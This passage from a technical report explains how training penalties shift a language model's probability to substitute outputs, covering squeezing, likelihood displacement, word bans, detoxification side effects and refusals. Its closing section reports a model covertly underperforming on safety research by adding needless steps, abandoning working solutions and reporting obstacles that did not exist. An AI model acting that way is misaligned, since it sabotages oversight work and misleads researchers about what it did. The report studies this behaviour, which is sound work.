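The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The average in the second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. Each output's new probability is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

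Now suppose the developer penalises a set of outputs $A$, such as all those with slurs, and gives every other output a reward of zero. For any two outputs $y$ and $y'$ outside $A$, the exponentials equal one and $Z$ cancels, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}.$$

At the optimum, the probability of every unpenalised output rises by the same percentage, whether the output paraphrases a penalised slur or changes the subject. If a coded insult was a tenth as likely as a polite reply before the penalty, it is still a tenth as likely afterwards, so training does not favour close substitutes for the slur.

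If the slurs start with probability $a$ and the coded insults with probability $b$, the diversion share, which is the fraction of the slurs' lost probability that goes to the coded insults, is $b/(1-a)$. This share doesn't depend on how severe the penalty is, though a more severe penalty moves more probability. The share can't exceed 100%, so at this optimum a penalty never increases the total number of bad outputs.

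### An ordinary prompt and a hostile one

Suppose that, on some prompt, a model writes a slur 10% of the time, a coded insult 5% of the time and harmless text 85% of the time. Removing the slurs completely leaves 90% of the probability, which is then rescaled to 100%. Coded insults rise from 5% to $5/90$, or 5.6%, and harmless text rises to 94.4%, so harmless text gains almost all the probability that slurs lost.

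On a hostile prompt, where a user is trying to get an insult, the three figures might be 60%, 30% and 10%. Removing the slurs raises coded insults from 30% to $30/40$, or 75%. The diversion share is also 75%, since 45 of the 60 percentage points taken from slurs went to coded insults. If a coded insult does over a third more harm than a slur, the penalty increases the expected harm on this prompt.

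The same rule produces both results, and averaging over prompts can hide the second. Suppose one prompt in ten is hostile and the other nine yield only harmless text. Then 1,000 outputs contain 60 slurs, 30 coded insults and 910 harmless texts. The penalty affects only the hostile prompts, where the diversion share is 75%, so afterwards there are 75 coded insults and 925 harmless texts. Estimating the share from the combined outputs would give only about 3%, because coded insults are 30 of the 940 unpenalised texts.

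The overall diversion share is an average over prompts, weighted by how many slurs each prompt used to produce. If half the slurs came from hostile prompts like this one and half from ordinary prompts like the first, the share would be about 40%. To predict displacement, a developer therefore has to look at what else the model writes on the prompts where it writes slurs.

A reward for the forbidden content makes its disguised versions more likely before any safety penalty applies. In the firework example, the exact figures scored 0.9 for helpfulness and the general answer 0.5. Suppose the model initially gives the figures plainly 10% of the time, in disguise 0.1% of the time, and the general answer otherwise, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The helpfulness reward makes each dangerous version $e^{4}$, or about 55, times more likely relative to the general answer. With this reward alone, the disguised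 version appears 0.9% of the time. If the safety penalty then removes only the plain version, that rises to 5.7%. The diversion share is also 5.7%, about 50 times the share calculated from the starting model's probabilities.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning in practice mostly reweights what a model could already do, as the formula implies. Wu and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, logic, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models still solved 93–99% of the questions that their starting models could solve given many attempts. At most 2% of the questions the trained models solved were ones their starting models had not. On a hard graph-colouring task, one trained model succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting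 model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each.

If insults behave like these answers, the model will probably replace them with outputs it could already write. The formula doesn't fully explain the results, though. Most of the trained models lost more questions than they gained, including one that lost 175 and gained 48, and rescaling by a common factor would not make unpenalised answers disappear like this.

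### What one update does

Real training moves towards an optimum in many small steps, usually stops before reaching it, and often has little or no penalty for drifting. Without that penalty, a model that always replaces slurs with coded insults gets the same reward as one that always replies politely, so the result depends on the path that training takes.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what a penalty does to each token in a single step. A model first gives every token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

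$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If the model writes token $A$ and receives a penalty, the logits change in proportion to

$$\Delta z_A = -p_A(1-p_A), \qquad \Delta z_v = p_A\, p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v.$$

Zhu and colleagues describe penalising an output as a soft redistribution of its probability to other outputs, guided by the probabilities the model already gave them. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems using only the penalties for wrong answers. Its first-attempt success rate on test problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. The best standard method, which also rewarded right answers, reached 76.6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on penalties solved 96.9%, the same as before training, while a model trained only on its right answers solved 91.2%.

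Penalising wrong answers made right answers more likely without anyone rewarding them, presumably because they were often the model's next most likely outputs. On a hostile prompt, the next most likely outputs may be coded insults, and penalising slurs would make those more likely by the same mechanism. Zhu and colleagues also see an advantage in the updates stopping once the model no longer makes the mistake. A penalty on slurs would likewise stop having an effect once the slurs were gone, regardless of what had replaced them.

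The update differs from the optimum in an important way. To keep the ratios between unpenalised tokens constant, all their logits would have to rise by the same amount. Here the likelier tokens' logits rise more, so the likelier tokens pull ahead. The softmax rule implies that an unpenalised token gains probability in a small step only if

$$p_v > \sum_{u \neq A} p_u^2 - p_A(1-p_A).$$

Suppose slurs, coded insults and harmless text are each a single token. On the ordinary prompt, the right-hand side is 0.635, so harmless text gains probability and the coded insult, whose probability is only 0.05, loses some. On the hostile prompt, the right-hand side is −0.14, so harmless text and the coded insult both gain probability.

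The next table compares the result of continuing small steps until slurs fall to 1.5% with the optimum for a drift penalty that also leaves slurs at 1.5%.

| | Slurs | Coded insults | Harmless text | Diversion share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, before | 10% | 5% | 85% | |
| At the optimum | 1.5% | 5.5% | 93% | 5.6% |
| After repeated steps | 1.5% | 2% | 96% | about −33% |
| Hostile prompt, before | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
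| At the optimum | 1.5% | 74% | 25% | 75% |
| After repeated steps | 1.5% | 94% | 5% | about 109% |

Without a drift penalty, results for the ordinary prompt are better than the optimum, and suppression spreads to coded insults. Results for the hostile prompt are much worse, with a diversion share above 100% and harmless text at half its original level.

The probability of harmless text on the hostile prompt first rises to about 12%, while slurs are still common, and then falls. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, explain why the direction changes. Penalising the most likely token flattens the distribution, while penalising a less likely one tends to push probability towards the most likely. In this example, the slur is the most likely token at first, but the coded insult later overtakes it. Further penalties on the slur then raise the probability of the insult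 and lower that of the harmless text.

The three-token example is crude because a real model has many ways to be polite and many ways to be rude, and the update depends on the probability of each token rather than the total for each category. If the 85% probability of harmless text were split among 17 phrases at 5% each, a coded insult at 5% would have no disadvantage against any of them. But the basic effect carries over to language models. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similarly simplified model with fixed features, and notes that several of the effects it describes also appear when developers fine-tune real language models.

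### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a simple classifier, pushing down one output always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. The remaining outputs can gain or lose probability, though generally the likely ones gain and the unlikely ones lose. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or when the penalised output was unlikely to begin with.

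Penalising an output that is already rare has the largest side effects. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains this with two logits, −10 for the output to suppress and 10 for another. An update can lower an output's probability by reducing the numerator of its softmax fraction or by increasing the denominator. The numerator, $e^{-10}$, is already tiny. The denominator is a sum of exponentials, and raising the largest logit increases it the most. The update therefore also makes the most likely output more likely, and all other outputs lose probability.

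Ren and Sutherland tested whether this happens in language models by training small ones, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using DPO on 5,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. During training, they tracked the probabilities of other answers to 500 of the prompts, including ChatGPT's rewordings of the chosen and rejected answers.

The rejected answers became less likely, as intended. So did their rewordings, which never appeared in the training data, though more slowly. Even the chosen answers and their rewordings became less likely. Almost the only sequence that became more likely was the one built from the model's own top choice at each position, whose average log-probability rose from −113 to −63. These top choices need not be good ones. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could explain why models trained this way sometimes keep repeating the same phrase.

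Rewordings of a rejected answer are about as near to it as any output could be, and they lost probability. This is evidence against the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy, at least for these models. Part of the loss was a general decline in nearly all the answers tracked, but rewordings of rejected answers fell faster than rewordings of chosen ones, so the penalty on an answer did extend to its neighbours. Those neighbours may also include answers with different meanings, since Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all the ChatGPT answers as very similar to one another, however different their meanings.

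They also tested whether the low probability of the rejected answers was the cause. Before DPO, they trained some models to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers, which made the rejected ones more likely. During DPO, the probability of other answers then fell more slowly, and that of the model's top choice rose less. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred these models' answers to those of the ordinary models 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Ren warns that the method would be risky if the rejected answers were offensive, since it starts by teaching the model to write them.

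### When rewordings do gain

The best counterexample comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used questions about fictional authors. One asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in, and the model had learned to answer that she writes in English "to reach a global audience". After the model was trained to suppress that sentence, the sentence's probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a standard measure of word overlap with the original answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The model's new answer was "She mainly writes in English", which still names the language despite the drop in both measures.

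Li and colleagues checked that this was not limited to one example. They sampled many answers from the original model, Llama 3.2 1B, and sorted them into groups by probability. Another language model judged the most likely group to be closest in meaning to the suppressed answers. They then tracked the groups while training with two methods. Under negative preference optimization, which reduces the pressure on answers that have already become unlikely, the most likely group gained probability and kept it. Under plain gradient ascent, which keeps pushing the target down, that group gained probability at first but then collapsed along with the rest of the model, with one answer becoming the word "always" repeated over and over.

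The rewordings became more likely here but less likely in Ren and Sutherland's experiment, probably because they came from different sources. ChatGPT wrote the ones that fell, and the models being trained may have given them fairly low probability from the start. The ones that rose were the model's own most likely answers. A question about a memorised fact is also rather like the hostile prompt, since nearly every answer the model is likely to give contains the same information. In both experiments, probability moved to outputs that were already likely, but those outputs were close in meaning to the suppressed one only in this experiment.

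The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) claims that complete suppression necessarily moves probability into "adjacent regions of the output space", including some outputs with the same meaning. The softmax function does require the lost probability to move to other outputs, but it doesn't require those outputs to be adjacent.

### When the preferred answer falls too

Sometimes the probability goes to the opposite of what the developer wanted. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely even though DPO has done all it has to do, which is to raise that answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. (The term is narrower than "displacement" elsewhere in this report, because it refers only to the chosen answer losing probability, whatever replaces it.) If the chosen answer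 falls from 60% to 30% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%, the ratio between them grows from 3 to 30, and the other 69% is available to answers that nobody labelled.

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues asked a model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They trained it on a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred word, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest average fall in the preferred word's probability during training.

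| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | No (as a different token), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | yes |

Some of the gains are harmless because they go to another token for the same word, such as "No" with or without a space in front. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", which has a similar meaning, also made "Yes" much more likely. In the last row, the paired words have opposite meanings, and the probability went to other spellings of "Yes".

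The explanation lies in how a model computes logits. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, $h$, called a hidden embedding, and it has a fixed-length list $W_v$ for every token. The logit is their inner product, $z_v = \langle W_v, h \rangle$, which is large when the two lists point in similar directions. Training on this pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, so each other token's log-probability changes by an amount proportional to

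$$\langle W_v,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle,$$

plus a constant that is the same for all of them.

Suppose these lists had only two numbers, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how ordinary it is as a short reply. "No" might be (2, 1), "Never" (2.5, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, 2). Most of the negativity cancels out, and the small remainder favours less negative words. The inner products with this difference are 1 for "No", −3.25 for "Never" and 3 for "Yes". "Yes" gains the most because training on this pair pushes the model away from "Never", and "Yes" is less like "Never" than "No" is.

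For answers longer than one token, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

If $H^+$ is (3, 1) and $H^-$ is (4, 1), the score is $13 - 10 = 3$. If $H^-$ is (−1, 2) instead, the score is $-1 - 10 = -11$. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models separately on sets of 512 pairs, ranging from very low-scoring sets to very high-scoring ones. The order of the scores exactly matched the order of the falls. With low-scoring pairs, the preferred answers became more likely, as intended. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not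 predict the falls, so similar wording does not explain them. Length matters to some extent, since pairs often score high when the dispreferred answer is longer.

The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and another model labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to a slightly worse one. After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates were similar on prompts not used in training.

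This is a severe case of displacement as defined here, because the penalised output was a somewhat clumsy refusal and the substitute was help with an unsafe request. A developer looking for the nearest unpenalised alternative would have checked for other refusals. Instead, penalising one refusal made similar refusals less likely, including the one the developer preferred, and made compliance more likely.

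Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and made refusals more common. Training on human-labelled answers from a wider range of models did the same. Pairs of similar answers therefore seem to be the cause. Razin and colleagues also note that direct preference training often improves models in other respects, which suggests that likelihood displacement is frequently harmless. They add that it is hard to predict in general which answers will gain probability.

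The same geometry could help with slurs. If a model represents a slur and a coded insult as similar, pushing down the slur should also push down the coded insult and raise something unlike both, possibly a polite reply.

### Likelihood against similarity

A coded insult on a hostile prompt is subject to both influences. It is likely, which helps it to absorb the slur's probability, and it is similar to the slur, which drags it down. The three-token example can include both if training changes only the hidden embedding $h$. Give each token's list a length of 1, let $s$ be the similarity between the slur and the coded insult (the inner product of their lists), and let harmless text be unrelated to either. A small penalty on the slur then changes the other two logits in proportion to

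$$p_{\text{coded}} - s\,(1 - p_{\text{slur}}) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The first expression contains the gain from being likely and, after the minus sign, the loss from being similar. The diversion shares for the first small step are:

| Similarity of slur and coded insult | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt (10%, 5%, 85%) | −19% | −34% | −44% | −50% |
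| Hostile prompt (60%, 30%, 10%) | 85% | 75% | 53% | −50% |

On both prompts, the more similar the model treats the coded insult as being to the penalised one, the lower the coded insult's probability ends up. If the model treats the two as identical, both fall by the same percentage. On the hostile prompt, though, the coded insult falls only when the similarity is above about 0.96. Displacement may so often look like a move to the nearest alternative because a prompt that makes one insult likely usually makes similar insults likely too, and they gain because they are likely, despite the similarity.

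Several papers from 2025 and 2026 give similar conditions for particular methods. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that how probability shifts under DPO depends on how likely each answer was initially and how similar the answers' gradients are. In experiments with DPO, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that answers similar to the preferred one also became more likely, and that one training pair could affect related answers in other pairs.

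Where the probability goes also depends on the source of the penalised outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalises only what the model writes, so most penalised outputs are fairly likely ones. DPO often uses answers written by people or other models, which the model may have had almost no chance of producing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative" of this kind. If a developer trained a polite chat model to reject slurs copied from the web, most of the probability would presumably go to whatever the model already preferred to write, such as a refusal.

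Reinforcement learning doesn't fully avoid squeezing. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that it works as intended while the model's probabilities are balanced, but that once one answer dominates, that answer gains the probability that unlikely answers lose. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on up to 10,000 problems and found that longer training did not steadily increase the number of competition problems it could solve in 128 attempts. They attribute this to squeezing, but rewarding right answers also concentrates probability, and their experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Peng and colleagues tracked models trained only on penalties and found that the top token's lead still grew, though more slowly than in ordinary training.

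In principle, a reward for a good answer to the same prompt can offset the squeezing. Ren shows that the effect cancels out if a model raises one token and lowers another with equal force in the same context. But this works only while the two answers share a context. If the chosen answer starts "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", they diverge at the second word, and squeezing can build up over the rest. In a simulation with 16 tokens, rewards alone spread probability over many tokens, while equal numbers of rewards and penalties concentrated it on a few.

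A penalty for drifting should also help, because it pulls the model back towards the optimum, where the ratios between unpenalised outputs are unchanged. DPO has such a penalty built in, with its own $\beta$, but according to *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), it still tends to push the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers towards zero.

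The balance may also shift during training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of DPO and found that raising the chosen answers shaped the model most early on, while lowering the rejected ones mattered more later. A test for coded insults after a short training run could therefore miss a substitute that would appear in a longer one.

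## What models write when words, toxic text or refusals are penalised

The mathematics suggests that penalised content should reappear in different wording mainly when the prompt calls for that content. Experiments on banned words, toxic text and refusals mostly fit this prediction, although few of them involved training a model with a penalty and then checking what it wrote instead.

### Words the task calls for

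The board game Taboo is an extreme case, because a player has to convey a meaning without the words that most naturally express it. Each card gives a target word for the other players to guess and forbids several related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian cards to two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before its answer.

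They enforced the ban in three ways. The first listed the forbidden words in the prompt and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root. The second blocked the words during writing, either by ruling out in advance every token that matched a forbidden stem or by checking each finished word and making the model choose again if the stem matched. The third, which they tried only on Gemma, pushed the model's internal activations away from the features most associated with the forbidden words, without mentioning those words in the prompt. The table shows how many descriptions obeyed the rules.

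| | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 25–34% | 24.7% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Stems blocked in advance | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Each word checked | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Activations changed | 55.7% | | |

With the stems blocked, the models had to use synonyms and paraphrases. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which the prompt had not told the models to avoid and the block did not cover. When run without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in up to 18% of its descriptions.

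Human players guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written with blocked words, 31% of those written with changed activations and 23% of those written with the ban in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking the obvious words pushes a model towards more precise paraphrases, while a model merely told to avoid them writes something cautious and uninformative. With only 160 guesses across all conditions, some of the difference may be chance. People guessed 85–95% of the targets from descriptions by other people, so the model-written paraphrases either lost a lot of the meaning or were poor to begin with.

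Blocking words can also suppress harmless ones. One card forbids the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". Blocking its stems in advance ruled out 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words that began with the same letters.

None of these bans involved training, so they weren't penalties in the sense used here. The game also resembles a hostile prompt, because a good answer has to convey the forbidden content. It shows that models can find substitutes when a task requires them. A trained penalty might make those substitutes less likely too, as happened with rewordings of rejected answers in Ren and Sutherland's experiment.

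### Stock phrases and stock names

Developers have trained models to avoid "slop", the words and phrases that make AI prose easy to recognise. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B used the name Elara in stories about 85,000 times as often as people do. They compiled lists of thousands of such words and phrases and trained the model not to write them.

Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), stops a story just before a banned phrase and trains only the next token. It lowers the logit of the token that would begin the phrase, such as "Elara", relative to those of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". It stops pushing once an alternative leads by a set margin. A further term discourages changes to the logits of all the other tokens:

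$$\frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{j \in N} \left(z_j - z_j^{0}\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the set of other tokens, $z_j$ is a token's logit and $z_j^0$ is its logit before training. If these logits stay still, the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, as they do at the optimum with a drift penalty. Most of the lost probability should then go to the alternatives that the developer chose.

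| Gemma 3 12B | Banned phrases suppressed | Writing quality (out of 100) | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

With the longer list, DPO reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a quarter, as would be expected if squeezing concentrated probability on a few already likely words. FTPO largely avoided this, but its safeguards mattered a great deal. In a separate test without the rule that stops the pushing, FTPO suppressed 98% of the phrases, but the quality score fell to 19.6.

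Paech and colleagues did not count what replaced the phrases. Their measure of variety would detect a switch from a thousand clichés to one, but not to a thousand different ones. They mention earlier research on machine translation in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or closely related forms.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, did count the replacements, at least for names. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages and calculated the probability that two characters picked at random would share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

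$$\text{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i (c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 80 all have different names. The probability that two characters picked at random share a name is $380/9900$, or 3.8%. If a ban on "Elara" turns ten of the Elaras into Hemlocks and ten into Zephyrs, the probability falls to 1.8%, even though every Elara has been replaced by another overused name.

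Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model not to use its own 20 most common names. On average, the probability of a match on a name common before the ban fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, and the probability of a match on any other name rose from 0.2% to 1.4%, a diversion share of about 18%.

They call this a balloon effect, since squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another, and conclude that lists of banned names merely displace the repetition. Their own figures suggest that some of the repetition was displaced but most of it went away. The total probability of a match fell by more than three quarters, the most common name's share of characters fell from 21% to 8%, and the number of different names roughly doubled.

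Llama 3.3 70B was an exception to the average. It rarely named its characters until it received a list of forbidden names, and then it called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. The ban backfired here, raising the model's probability of a match from 2.8% to 8.1%. The new names were also odder in general, which a measure of repetition alone would not show. The share of characters with a first name found in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

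Names are an easy test, because a name does harm at worst by appearing too often, while each coded insult is harmful by itself. Spreading the replacements over many words would solve the problem with names but not the problem with insults.

The instruction in the prompt was again not a trained penalty, but one of the 20 models was a version of Gemma 3 27B that had been through FTPO. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that this model shows the same balloon effect, but their evidence is thin. The FTPO model's probability of a match was 4.4%, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary model. Elara, the ordinary model's second most common name, dropped out of the top three, and Flora entered it with 15 uses. But the most common name was still Tiber, which appeared 47 times instead of 68. The FTPO model also repeated its most common English sentence openings about half as much, but its most common Spanish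 opening did not change, so the training seems to have suppressed the openings only in English.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues' remedy keeps a running count of names. The model writes a story with blanks, proposes five sets of names and gives each a probability, and a program rejects sets with names that have become common. This cut the probability of a match to 0.4%, or 1.0% counting only first names. With this method, one model called its characters Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane. The surnames may come from the way the method asks for names and not from the rejections, but they make the repetition harder to detect with a simple count.

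### Toxic text

Filtering out toxic text can cause a different kind of harm. In 2021, two teams used toxicity classifiers to make models less offensive, and both found that the models got worse at handling text about minorities or in minority dialects.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained new copies after removing every page that scored above a threshold on Perspective, a toxicity classifier. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. On toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would score as toxic fell from 87% to 41%. Adding a second classifier, which rejected toxic continuations as the model produced them, lowered it to 8%. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic.

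To find out what this had cost, Welbl and colleagues measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. It is the average over the text's tokens of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Filtering raised the loss on everything, but not equally:

- The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the actresses.
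- It had predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans. Filtering damaged its predictions for Hispanic Americans the most.
- It had already been worse at tweets in African American English than at tweets in the English more typical of white Americans, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77. Filtering widened the gap.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results for GPT-2 medium with other methods, measured in perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss). A method that steers the model's internal state away from toxicity multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English,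 and another method, whose strength can be adjusted, raised that ratio to nearly 400 at its strongest settings.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the altered models with ones from the original. The altered models' continuations were less toxic but tended to go off topic, and more so when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. Much abuse also targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. A classifier trained on these comments treats the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity, and a model trained or steered with that classifier avoids both.

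Unlike models that switch to euphemisms, these models mostly lost the hostile meaning, along with harmless text that used similar words. They changed the subject or replied clumsily instead. This often harms the people the filter was supposed to protect. Someone who writes in African American English gets a worse answer, and gay people appear less often in what the model writes. As with over-refusal, the suppression has spread to the wrong outputs. A better detector of coded insults would not help, because these outputs contain no insults.

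Lowering the same score further can make matters worse. After the strictest filtering, 30% of the continuations that Perspective still rated above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the texts with very high scores to be harmless. A developer who drove the score to zero would largely be removing mentions of gay people.

The damage can also be almost invisible in the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter rejects outputs as the model writes them, but accepts any given text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most

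$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}.$$

Suppose a filter lets through only one in a hundred texts about actresses, each 100 tokens long. The loss on these texts can rise by no more than $4.6/100$, or 0.046, which is tiny compared with a loss of 3.4. The model would hardly ever mention actresses, but a developer who looked only at the loss would see almost no change.

These models are very old, but the classifiers around newer ones have similar faults. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters that developers use to clean training data and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers for harm. The table compares sentences that mention transgender people with sentences that mention cisgender (not transgender) people.

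| | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock (a list of sexual words) | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are so high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Hatebase, a list of slurs, showed the opposite pattern, at 5.7% and 3.5%, because it contains no slurs for transgender people.

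Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence was a reviewer's praise for a drag queen in a film. These percentages probably overstate the error, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. In the most extreme result, the list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, but this may be due more to pornographic websites than to the mentions themselves.

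The audit tested the classifiers, not models trained with them, so it can't show that current models write worse about transgender people as a result. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content in training data but also made vulnerable groups more under-represented. C4, which Welbl and colleagues used as their unfiltered starting point, had already been filtered with a list of banned words. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that this list removes a disproportionate amount of African American English.

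### Evasions and refusals

A model trained never to cause harm can satisfy its trainers by giving unhelpful answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that crowdworkers in their earlier work had preferred evasive replies to harmful requests, so the model learned to be evasive. After one objectionable question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

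The researchers responded by changing what the training rewarded. They wanted the new model to engage with harmful requests and explain its objections, so they told crowdworkers to prefer such answers to evasive ones when both were equally harmless. This mostly worked, although models trained for too long began to lecture users or add the same reassuring phrases to most of their answers. Evasive answers and stock phrases are both fairly mild substitutes for harmful answers. An explained objection at least lets the user know what the model will and won't help with, as do the partial answers that OpenAI planned for GPT-5.

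It would be much worse if a model stopped refusing openly and quietly did a bad job instead. OpenAI described something like this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. A project to test models for sabotage made no progress for days, until the researcher switched to another model.

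To test this, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, only the comments, the documentation and the names of variables and functions differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it did not. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI then left out more and more of the runs to see what the gap depended on:

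| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra expressed some doubt about the task but neither refused nor said it would hold back. This doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work, since whatever prompted the doubts may also have affected the work directly.

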